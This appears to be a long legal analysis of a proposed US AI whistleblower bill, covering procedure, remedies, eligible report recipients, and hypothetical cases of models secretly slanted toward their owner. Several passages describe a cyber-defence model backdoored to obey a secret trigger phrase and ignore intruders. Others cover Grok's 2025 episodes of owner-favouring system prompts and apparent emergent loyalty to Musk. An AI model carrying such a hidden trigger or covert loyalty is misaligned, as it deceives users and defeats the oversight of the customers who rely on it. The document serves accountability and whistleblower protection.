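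Read literally, the bill bars the lawsuit once either the three-year or the six-year limit has passed. The engineer knew the important facts on the day the company dismissed her, so she would have three years to sue. However, the ten-year limit would then have no effect, because the six-year limit would always expire first. That is a good argument for the reading that Gitau and colleagues prefer, which would give her six years, but she would be safer suing within three.

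### From the Labor Department to court

OSHA would first check whether the complaint, together with an interview, gives reason to think the report played a part in the dismissal. It would then have 60 days to investigate, and the company could respond and offer witnesses. If OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the engineer's claim, it would order the company to take her back. Either side could object within 30 days and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The case could then go to the Administrative Review Board and, after that, a federal appeals court.

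An objection by the company would suspend an order to pay money but not an order to reinstate her. This could matter a great deal because a full hearing and appeal can take years. But employers have sometimes resisted these early reinstatement orders, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the orders before the case is over.

The engineer could sue if 180 days passed without a final decision, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. In the example above, she could sue from late November if she had filed on 30 May. An early rejection by OSHA would become final only if she did not object within 30 days, and she could then no longer sue.

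### Proving why the company fired her

At the Labor Department, the engineer would have to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, but not that it was the main reason. OSHA lists evidence that can prove this, such as a dismissal soon after the report, hostility towards the report, changing explanations, and rules that the company does not apply to other staff. The company must also have known or suspected that she had reported something.

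The engineer would not have to prove that the company wanted revenge. The Supreme Court settled this for Sarbanes-Oxley in Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), a case with similar facts. Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank's clients and had to certify that it reflected his independent views. He said that two leaders of the trading desk had pressed him to slant his reports in favour of the bank's business. He told his supervisor, and the bank later fired him. The Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove "retaliatory intent". It would therefore not help the company if an executive said that he bore the engineer no ill will but could not keep someone who talks to regulators.

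An employee can still fail the contributing-factor test. In 2025 the Second Circuit overturned Murray's verdict for a second time because the trial judge had told the jury that a factor counts if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The court thought the report must actually have contributed. OSHA uses almost the same definition that the Second Circuit rejected, so the engineer could face a stricter test in New York than the one in the agency's rules.

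If she proved that her report contributed to her firing, the company could still win by showing that it would have fired her anyway. It would need "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that its account must be highly probable, not just more likely than not. A long record of poor performance reviews from before the report might be enough, but reviews that became critical the week afterwards would probably weaken the company's case. Refusing to carry out the order could damage her case most under this defence, because the company may be able to show that it always fires people who refuse assignments.

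A gap in the bill could make the test harder to meet in court. The bill adopts the airline statute's burdens of proof for complaints to the Labor Department, but its provisions on district court actions do not mention them. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies them to both. The company could therefore argue in court that "because of" has its ordinary meaning, which under other employment laws requires the engineer to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report.

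She could reasonably answer that the lawsuit replaces a complaint the Secretary has been too slow to decide, and that it would be odd for the agency's delay to make her claim harder to prove. Gitau and colleagues praise the bill's burden of proof without noting the gap, and the sponsors probably did not intend it. But a judge might follow the text, and until a court decides the question, an engineer with mixed evidence may be better off staying with the Labor Department.

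### What she could recover

The engineer might not want her job back if it meant returning to the team that carried out the order. Under the money-laundering rule, OSHA can order the company to keep paying a worker without taking her back if returning would be inadvisable. This is an exception, and neither the company nor the worker can choose it.

Suppose she earned $20,000 a month and was out of her job for 18 months, losing $360,000 in salary. For the last eight months she worked elsewhere for $15,000 a month, and the $120,000 she earned there reduces her back pay to $240,000. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", so the subtraction should come first, and she would receive $480,000 plus interest. If the doubling came first, she would receive $600,000 plus interest.

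Shares could matter more than salary. AI companies often promise employees shares that they receive in stages if they stay, and the shares not yet earned are called unvested. According to Gitau and colleagues, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They think the bill probably allows a worker to recover lost unvested equity, but describe the case law as thin and contested. In Shah v. Skillz, for instance, a court held that stock options are not wages.

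Suppose that shares worth $200,000 would have vested during the 18 months. If a court treated them as back pay, the company would owe double their value and the engineer's total would rise to $880,000. If the court treated them as ordinary damages, her total would be $680,000. If it found their value too speculative, her total would be $480,000. Her company is private, so its shares have no market price and the parties would have to argue about their value. OSHA already counts lost bonuses, commissions and retirement contributions as back pay, which helps her because shares that vest with continued work serve much the same purpose.

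The jury in Wadler's case found that he had lost $2.96 million, and the trial judge doubled that amount under the Dodd-Frank Act. The Ninth Circuit removed the extra $2.96 million because the Supreme Court had since held that Dodd-Frank does not protect people who report only inside their company. The AI bill would give double back pay for internal reports as well.

The employee's risk of having to pay the company's costs is small. If the Labor Department found her complaint frivolous or made in bad faith, it could order her to pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal fees.

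### Waivers and forced arbitration

Many employment contracts require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The bill bans using such clauses against whistleblowers, though its wording is slightly awkward because it refers to agreements that require arbitration "prior to seeking relief". The company might argue that the ban doesn't cover a clause that sends the whole dispute to arbitration. But such a clause would plainly alter her right to sue, and the bill forbids any agreement that does that.

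She could still settle. The airline procedures allow the worker, the employer and the Secretary to agree on a settlement before the final order, and Congress probably did not mean the ban on waivers to remove that option.

The ban would not stop a company from asking its staff to sign broad promises of silence. If OpenAI repeated its 2024 exit agreements, former employees who signed could still report an AI violation to an agency. If the company cancelled someone's vested equity because she had made such a report, that would probably be illegal retaliation. But presenting the agreement to everyone who leaves would not breach the bill, because it would not punish anyone for a report. Gitau and colleagues worry that such agreements would continue to frighten people who do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

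The bill protects only the "rights and remedies provided for in this section", so it overrides the engineer's confidentiality agreement only if her report qualifies. If a court decided that she could not reasonably have believed the order was an AI violation, she would lose her retaliation claim, and the company could try to enforce the agreement against her.

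## Who can receive the report

Even if the engineer reasonably believes that the order is an AI violation, the bill protects her only if she tells someone on its list, which does not include journalists. The FTC is the natural choice if she thinks the company is deceiving consumers, and any member of Congress is a safe choice whatever her legal theory. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a state attorney general and an outside director of the company are less certain choices.

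### The bill's list

The U.S. Senate bill lists three kinds of recipient outside the company and two inside it:

- the "appropriate regulatory official" or the Attorney General;
- "a regulatory or law enforcement agency";
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a person at the employer with supervisory authority over the worker;
- another individual working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct, or do something else about it.

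The bill does not rank these recipients, so the engineer can go to an agency without telling her manager first, and she can report to several at once.

The word "appropriate" limits the first item but not the second. If she sent a complaint about deceptive advertising to the Federal Election Commission, she would have chosen the wrong agency, but it would still be "a regulatory agency". The company could reply that Congress would not have written "appropriate" if any agency would do. She probably has the better argument, because few workers know exactly which agency handles what.

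### Matching the recipient to the wrongdoing

The best recipient is usually one that can act on the kind of wrongdoing she believes she has found.

| What she believes the order involves | Where she could report it | What the recipient could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving consumers | FTC | Demand documents and testimony, then sue or settle | It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 |
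| Defrauding paying customers | Justice Department or FBI | Search premises, question witnesses, prosecute | Prosecutors must prove a scheme to get money or property |
| Misleading a government customer | The customer agency's inspector general, or the Justice Department | Subpoena records; sue under the False Claims Act | The agency may have known about the slant and kept paying |
| Illegally helping a federal candidate | FEC | Investigate and seek civil penalties | Four commissioners must vote to investigate |
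| Exposing the model's weights to theft | FBI, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The FBI can investigate a theft; CISA can advise on repairs | CISA has little power to compel a company to act |
| Hiding a product's danger | The product's regulator, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a heater | Investigate the product and seek a recall | It may think the model is someone else's concern |
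| Harm that breaks no clear law | A member or committee of Congress | Hold hearings, demand evidence, change the law | It cannot punish the company |

The FTC suits the basic case best because the proof is inside the company. The agency can order a company to produce internal messages and training instructions before deciding whether to sue, and the engineer could tell FTC staff which documents to ask for.

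The Justice Department changed how it handles AI cases in October 2026, when Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the Trump administration's new name for AI. The department announced the task force on 5 November. Its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, covers "corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". A company that sold subscriptions by lying about its model's neutrality would fit that description.

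The engineer would not have to approach the task force herself, because a report to a local FBI office could reach it through prosecutors. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that prosecutors should, on request, notify the task force when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. Her report might not be a priority there, since the memorandum also mentions foreign states and international criminal organisations, and flattery of a businessman is a much smaller matter.

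If the company sold the model to an agency, the agency's inspector general would be a better choice than its purchasing staff. Inspectors general investigate fraud and waste and can subpoena a contractor's records. Many employ investigators who can make arrests, so their offices seem to count as law enforcement. A purchasing officer neither regulates the company nor enforces criminal law, so the AI bill might not cover a report to one, though the separate law for federal contractors' employees does cover reports to the officials who oversee a contract.

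A complaint to the FEC would quickly reveal who made it. The complainant must give her name and swear to the complaint, and the FEC must notify the accused within five days. The FEC may then be unable to act. In 2025, departures left it with too few commissioners to open investigations.

Cybersecurity officials would be a poor choice for the basic case. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define an incident as an AI agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that get around its operator's controls. They treat a deliberately backdoored model's actions as instructed. A model that obeys a secret phrase, or praises the owner on the chief executive's orders, would not meet that definition. The engineer would have more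 reason to contact CISA or the FBI if she found that outsiders could copy the model's weights.

### The government's AI testing centre

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) has staff who would understand her report. It tests advanced models, and an evaluation it published in 2025 measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Testing whether a model favours its owner would require similar skills.

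It is struggling, though. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could then alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money.

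The centre also has no evident power to penalise a company or make it submit a model. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a presidential order that asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review before release. The president gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the job of designing the tests.

The company could therefore argue that the centre is not a "regulatory" agency. The engineer could answer that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which does regulate. In June 2026 the department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both from public use until the department lifted the controls. Her argument would be stronger if she had addressed the report to the department, because a court might look at the work of the office that received it. Sending a copy to the FTC would be safer still.

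A second copy helps only if the company knows about it. Suppose her manager finds her email to the centre but doesn't know she also wrote to the FTC, and the company fires her over the email. She would struggle to show that the FTC letter contributed to her dismissal. She could reduce this risk by naming every recipient at the top of each copy.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, separate from the Justice Department's task force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the new force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* says the force's job is to coordinate the government's approach to AI and lists three other leaders, including the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

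The Force has no known power to investigate a company. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing the AI companies' White House accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority he would have.

A report to the Force might therefore not count as a report to a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". Under freedom of information law, courts do not treat a body that only advises and assists the president as an agency, and the company could make a similar argument about the Force. A letter to Ferguson at the FTC would count, because he is clearly a regulatory official there.

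Who can receive the report may change in early 2027. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Force will also review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, so it could recommend a new channel. That review might not consider workers who report a deliberate slant in a model, since no hack is involved.

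### Reporting inside the company

The engineer's team leader can receive the report because he supervises her. Read literally, the bill also covers a report to the chief executive, who has authority over everyone at the company. It does not exclude a supervisor who is responsible for the misconduct. If she told such a supervisor that his order would mislead customers and he immediately fired her, she could argue that she had made a protected report.

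Company lawyers, compliance officers and the head of safety also qualify if she reasonably believes they can do something about the order. Sarbanes-Oxley requires that the colleague actually have that authority, but the AI bill would still protect her if she were reasonably mistaken about it.

An outside director, meaning a board member with no other job at the company, is a harder case. An employee might want to tell a director because the board can usually dismiss the chief executive. But the bill requires the recipient to be an individual "working for the employer", and the company could argue that directors oversee the business on behalf of its shareholders. It could also argue that one director has no power to act alone.

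The engineer could reasonably reply that the bill does not require the recipient to be an employee, and that directors usually do work for a company and often receive fees for it. Sarbanes-Oxley also uses the phrase "working for the employer", and the Ninth Circuit overturned part of Wadler's verdict against Bio-Rad for reasons other than his having reported to the board's audit committee. A court would probably accept a report to the board, but also sending it to the company's general counsel would avoid the argument.

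Some outside auditors may also be able to receive a protected report. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that six companies agreed to audits and third-party evaluations under the White House accord. An auditor whom the company pays to examine its models arguably works for it and has authority to investigate. An unpaid evaluator from an independent organisation is less likely to qualify.

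An internal report is unlikely to stop the order if the owner wants the model to praise him. In a privately held company he may choose the directors, who would probably not overrule him. The report could still prompt a lawyer to warn the chief executive that the company was taking a legal risk.

### State attorneys general and foreign regulators

A state attorney general enforces the state's consumer protection law and can usually demand documents from a company, so the office fits the bill's phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" well. A state attorney general would have to qualify under that phrase, because the bill's separate reference to "the Attorney General" almost certainly means the head of the U.S. Justice Department.

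Other whistleblower laws support both sides. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency. The AI bill's list is very similar but leaves out "Federal", which suggests that its sponsors wanted to include state agencies. The company could respond that the 2010 law protecting consumer finance workers expressly mentions state and local authorities, so Congress would have mentioned them here if it had meant to include them.

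Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list, as part of a proposal to cover breaches of state AI laws, which implies that they do not think the current wording settles the point. The engineer's reading is probably the better one, because the missing word is hard to explain otherwise, but no court has considered it. An engineer in California has another reason to include a state official, because California's whistleblower law protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency when the worker reasonably believes the conduct is illegal.

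Without the word "Federal", the text does not clearly exclude foreign agencies either, such as the European Union's AI Office, which has a channel for AI whistleblowers. But a court would probably assume that Congress meant American agencies, so someone who reported only to the AI Office would run a serious risk of having no protection.

### The Labor Department

The Labor Department is the easiest agency to approach by mistake. It decides whether a company has illegally punished a worker, not whether a chatbot deceives the public. If the engineer reported the slant only to the Labor Department, she could say she had told a regulatory agency, but the department would not investigate the model.

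Timing also matters. If the company fires her for some other reason before she tells anyone about the order, a later complaint to the Labor Department describing the order cannot have caused the dismissal.

She could not count on the Labor Department to pass her information on. The bill takes its procedures from an airline statute that requires the department to notify the Federal Aviation Administration of each complaint. The bill changes that rule to require notice to the people named in the complaint, including the employer, but not to the FTC or any other AI regulator, so she would have to tell those agencies herself.

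### Journalists and the public

The bill does not protect a worker who takes the story to a newspaper or posts it online. She could argue that a newspaper story would bring the order to an agency's attention, but the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in Tides v. Boeing (2011). Boeing had fired two auditors who gave information to a Seattle newspaper. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley should protect them because news stories can lead Congress and regulators to act. The court held that the law protects only reports to the recipients it lists, and the press is not one of them.

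Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure in some circumstances. They call the idea unprecedented in the United States, which is too broad, because Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, won protection under the civil service law for what she told a *Washington Post* reporter. That law does not help the engineer, though, because she works for a private company.

If an agency read a newspaper story based on the engineer's leak and contacted her, the bill would protect the help she gave its investigators but not the leak itself, and the company could say that it fired her for leaking. If she reported to an agency or a member of Congress before speaking to a journalist, that report would be protected, but the company could still try to prove that it would have fired her for the leak alone.

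### When the owner has influence over the agency

The owner of a widely used chatbot may have powerful friends, and an agency that could stop the chatbot's slant may be unwilling to offend him. The bill would still protect the engineer if the agency ignored her, because protection depends on who receives the report, not on what they do with it. But an official who is friendly with the owner could reveal her name to the company, and if she lost her career as a result, a legal claim would do little to make up for it.

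*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over the chip maker Nvidia that shows why a whistleblower might worry about who receives a report. According to *The New York Times*, Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions.

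A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The sequence of events does not prove that Nvidia's lawyers caused the transfer, and the dispute did not involve a whistleblower. Still, an engineer whose employer had a close relationship with the department could reasonably hesitate to report to its AI testing centre.

Going to another federal agency may not solve the problem if the owner's influence reaches the White House. Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so even these internal watchdogs keep their jobs only as long as the president allows it. The FTC's chairman helps lead a group that reports to the president. These are good reasons for her not to rely on one agency, though they don't show that an inspector general or the FTC would bury a report about a particular company.

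State attorneys general do not answer to the president. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026, which may make those offices more willing to challenge an owner with friends in the administration. But state officials can also have ties to local companies, and the legal uncertainty about state agencies remains.

### The case for Congress

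Reporting to Congress avoids most of these problems. The bill covers reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee", including members with no responsibility for AI, so the company could not argue about whether the recipient was regulatory, appropriate or federal. Members do not work for the president, and the owner would find it much harder to influence both parties in both chambers than to influence one agency head.

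Congress can also investigate conduct that breaks no law, because it may want to change the law. This matters for a hidden loyalty because the FTC might decide that flattering the owner is not deceptive enough to be illegal. But the bill would protect the engineer only if she reasonably believed that the order was an AI violation, so a senator might find her story important and she could still be unprotected.

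When Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, they will gain subpoena power. A committee could then demand the chief executive's messages and the criteria staff used to grade the model's answers. Until then, a Democratic member can receive a report and ask the company questions, but only Republican-led committees can compel answers.

Incoming leaders have promised to use these powers. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night that Congress would have to "plant new forests" for all its subpoenas. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings, document requests and testimony from executives in early 2027. It also reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five leading AI developers to tell Congress about safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour by their models, within 48 hours of detecting them. A company might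 not count a slant it ordered as an incident, so Congress would probably learn about it only from an insider.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the FTC. She wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Her committee would be a natural recipient if the engineer thought the FTC was ignoring a deception case. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of promised investigations also has a category for ties between the White House and the technology industry, which would be relevant if the owner were close to the president. But these statements mostly concern safety incidents, chips and political influence, and none includes a promise to look for hidden loyalties.

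It is not yet clear which committee would lead an investigation. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues note a later report in Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdiction. The dispute could delay an investigation but would not affect the engineer's protection, because a report to any committee qualifies.

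The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by members of both parties, plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. A caucus is not a committee, so she should write to one of its members by name.

Reporting to Congress has drawbacks as well. Congress cannot fine the company, prosecute the chief executive or give the engineer her job back, and the company could fight a subpoena in court for months. A member might also publish what she sends. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, but that protection does not cover her. She would be wise to ask for confidentiality in writing and leave out technical secrets that the member does not need.

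An aide would probably read her report first. The bill does not mention congressional staff, whereas the law for federal contractors' employees covers reports to a committee's representative. A court would probably treat an aide as acting for the member, but she can avoid the question by addressing the report to the member or the committee.

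## Five orders tested against the bill

The bill would probably protect an employee who reported hidden control over a military or cyber model, or a false promise of neutrality to a federal agency. An employee who reported a shopping assistant that secretly steers buyers would also have a good claim. A secret slant towards a political candidate is much harder to bring under the bill. The Grok episodes of 2025 had several causes, and only some of them would have given an xAI employee something protected to report. In the first four cases, the engineer again knows of the order first-hand, reports it to someone the bill lists and loses her job for it.

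### A shopping assistant that steers buyers

Suppose an online shop's assistant promises to find "the best match for your needs", but the chief executive tells the team to train it to prefer brands the owner secretly controls. When a customer asks for the quietest kettle under $50, the assistant shows the owner's $48 kettle, although a rival's quieter one costs $35. The engineer could reasonably believe that this deceives consumers. She could also show more easily than in the basic case that the slant affects what people buy, because the company has probably measured whether the new recommendations raised the owner's sales.

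The company would answer that customers expect a shop to promote its own goods. That argument is strong if the kettle carries the shop's name, but weak if nobody can tell who owns the brand. The company might also call its shopping app an ordinary product with AI embedded in it, so the engineer should describe how the team trained the model as well as what the app recommends.

Clear disclosure would change the result, as the FTC accepts in its draft policy statement. If a label beside each recommendation disclosed that the shop's owner also owned the brand, the engineer would have little to report.

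### A model sold to a federal agency as neutral

Suppose a federal agency uses the company's model to summarise bids from suppliers. The company has told the agency in writing that it did not train the model to favour anyone, but the chief executive ordered the team to make it favour the owner's businesses, one of which is bidding. The engineer has a strong claim under the federal-law part of the bill because she can point to a false document, a payment and a decision the bias could distort. Her claim depends heavily on the written statement. If the company had promised nothing about neutrality and the agency had never asked, she would have to argue that the company's silence was fraudulent.

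The company's best defence is that the agency would have paid anyway. The New Republic (2026), in a commentary critical of the Trump administration, notes that the government's AI purchasing programme gave its cheapest deal to xAI a couple of months after that company's chatbot had praised Hitler. A company could cite such a purchase to argue that agencies care little about neutrality. The comparison is weak because the press had reported the chatbot's remarks, while the agency in this case knows nothing about the slant. Officials who would tolerate an offensive chatbot might also still refuse to pay for one that tilts contracts towards its owner.

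The bill's danger provision would help the engineer only if the bids were for something like parachutes or medical equipment. She also needs the bill less here than in the other cases, because existing laws on government contracts already protect her.

### A slant before an election

Suppose six weeks before a Senate election the chief executive tells the team to make the chatbot praise one candidate's record and dwell on his opponent's scandals. The owner supports the candidate but has not spoken to the campaign. The engineer's best argument is deception, because a political slant fits the FTC's phrase "undisclosed ideological objectives" better than praise for a businessman. That argument would be stronger if the company had promised political objectivity. OpenAI, for example, says it designed ChatGPT to stay objective by default in political conversations, according to Begeek's *Une étude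 pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The company would still have a strong First Amendment defence, and it could argue that a political slant does not affect what anyone buys.

A message from the campaign asking for the slant would change the result, because the company's help would then look like an illegal corporate contribution. The value of that help would not be hard to show, since campaigns can already pay consultants to get chatbots to give friendlier answers about their candidates, as The New Republic points out.

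The chatbot's answers alone would prove very little. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published a test of two models on nearly 500 midterm races. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the researchers used the developer interface and demanded the name of one candidate. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question.

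Parikh then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok refused to choose in 27. He concluded that GPT's preference was mostly in its parameters, and that Grok's depended on what it searched for and which sources it found. Neither result shows that an executive wanted a slant, so the engineer's knowledge of the order would be stronger evidence of intent than test answers, however many there were.

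Voters also seldom receive a direct recommendation. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. When asked for voting advice before the election, ChatGPT named a better match for the user's priorities in 2 of 576 answers. When the researchers asked afterwards whom people should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616. A hidden slant would therefore be more likely to reach voters through descriptions of the candidates, where it is harder to notice.

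The engineer could write to members of Congress from both parties, since either party might have a stake in the race, and to the FEC if the campaign was involved. A state attorney general might act faster. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to four technology companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, which he suggested might be consumer fraud. His letters show that a state official may take an interest in a chatbot's political answers, but possibly only because he dislikes them.

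### Concealed control of a cyber or military model

Suppose an electricity supplier and a military base use the company's model to watch their networks for intruders. On the chief executive's orders, the team has trained it to obey any instruction containing a secret phrase known to the owner. The owner could tell the model to ignore a particular intruder, and the customers, who do not know about this training, would see nothing wrong.

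This is the strongest of the five cases under the danger limb. The engineer can name the networks, explain how an attack would get through and describe the consequences, such as a power cut at a hospital. The company would say the danger is speculative because the owner does not intend to use the phrase. She could reply that the phrase might leak, and that customers cannot rely on a guard that someone else can switch off. A test in which the model let a simulated intruder through would make her report much stronger.

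The part of the bill covering violations of federal law could apply too, particularly if the company had assured the military that nobody outside the base could control the model. The owner would probably break federal computer crime law if he used the phrase to damage a customer's network, but building in that ability is less clearly an offence. The phrase would be an AI security vulnerability if the model also guarded servers holding state-of-the-art AI, because someone could steal that technology if the model ignored the intrusion.

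If the engineer's work is military, some of what she knows may be classified, and giving it to someone not cleared to receive it could be a crime. The bill protects only lawful acts, so it might not protect her if she sends classified information to the FTC or an ordinary congressional office. The Defense Department's inspector general is a safer choice.

Her claim would be much weaker if the customers had agreed to the arrangement in writing. A company might have good reasons for an emergency override, and a documented one that the customer can monitor is very different from a secret phrase.

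### What happened with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. In 2025 journalists and users documented several episodes in which it favoured Musk or his views.

**February.** xAI had left Grok's system prompt open for anyone to read, and users found an instruction in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked for approval. Babuschkin said the company reversed the change once people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

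**May.** For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites its reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

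SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to discuss the topic. xAI's statement confirms that there was an instruction, but Grok's answer is not evidence that executives approved it. According to IT-Online, xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up a monitoring team.

**July, the political changes.** The evidence of Musk's involvement is strongest for these changes. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes new instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

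*The New York Times* tested the effect of such instructions by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift, but it does not show who wrote them.

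The same month, Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (PolitiFact, 2025). The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

In July, the computer scientist Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. His *Grok* (2025) describes how it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed similar behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

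The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk's views. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt and said it was working on the underlying model. If the explanation is right, Grok acquired a kind of loyalty to its owner without anyone ordering it.

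In November, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* quotes Grok's claims that he was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, and says xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* points out that many of the questions were open-ended. That weakens his explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered the praise.

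These reports show that Musk publicly promised to change Grok's answers and that some answers then changed. None shows an executive ordering staff to make Grok favour Musk personally, or to hide that it did.

### Whether the bill would have helped an xAI employee

If the bill had been law in 2025, it would probably have protected an employee who reported the February instruction to the FTC. Musk promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and telling it to ignore sources critical of him directly contradicts that claim. The employee would not have needed to know whether Musk or a junior colleague was responsible. The FTC did not publish its draft policy until July 2026, but she could have relied on the older rule against misleading claims about a product.

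The New Republic notes that the FTC's draft mentions xAI only once, in a footnote quoting the company's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The magazine complains that the agency cited xAI as an example of how AI firms advertise accuracy but ignored the company's record. The footnote would still help an employee today, because the FTC treats such slogans as a reason for consumers to expect accurate answers.

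xAI's best reply would be that it hid nothing, since anyone could read the prompt. Few users ever do, so her belief could still be reasonable, but the company would have a much better argument than one that had kept its instructions secret. The argument is better still for the July political changes, because Musk openly presents Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* in 2026 that Grok was both "the only non-woke AI in existence" and "engineered to pursue maximum truth". Someone who noticed the first claim would expect a conservative slant, while someone who noticed the second might not.

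Proof that xAI had left an instruction out of its published prompts would change the verdict on those July changes. This is worth checking because the Convovo study found that each request to Grok through the developers' interface carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or small pieces of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. They may be harmless technical instructions, and the study dates from more than a year after the July changes. An employee who knew that the tokens told Grok to protect Musk's reputation, and that the published prompts did not mention this, would have a strong claim.

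The other episodes would have given an employee less to report. The change in May showed poor control over a text file, which is not enough to suggest that someone could steal the model, and xAI reversed it quickly. Spreading an inflammatory claim about South Africa is harmful, but it would be hard to identify a specific danger to the public from a few hours of posts. An employee who reported Grok's searches for Musk's opinions would have described behaviour that the company apparently had not intended. In November, an employee who knew only that Grok was flattering Musk would have had no violation to report. If she also had a message ordering the flattery, she would have been in much the same position as the engineer in the basic case.

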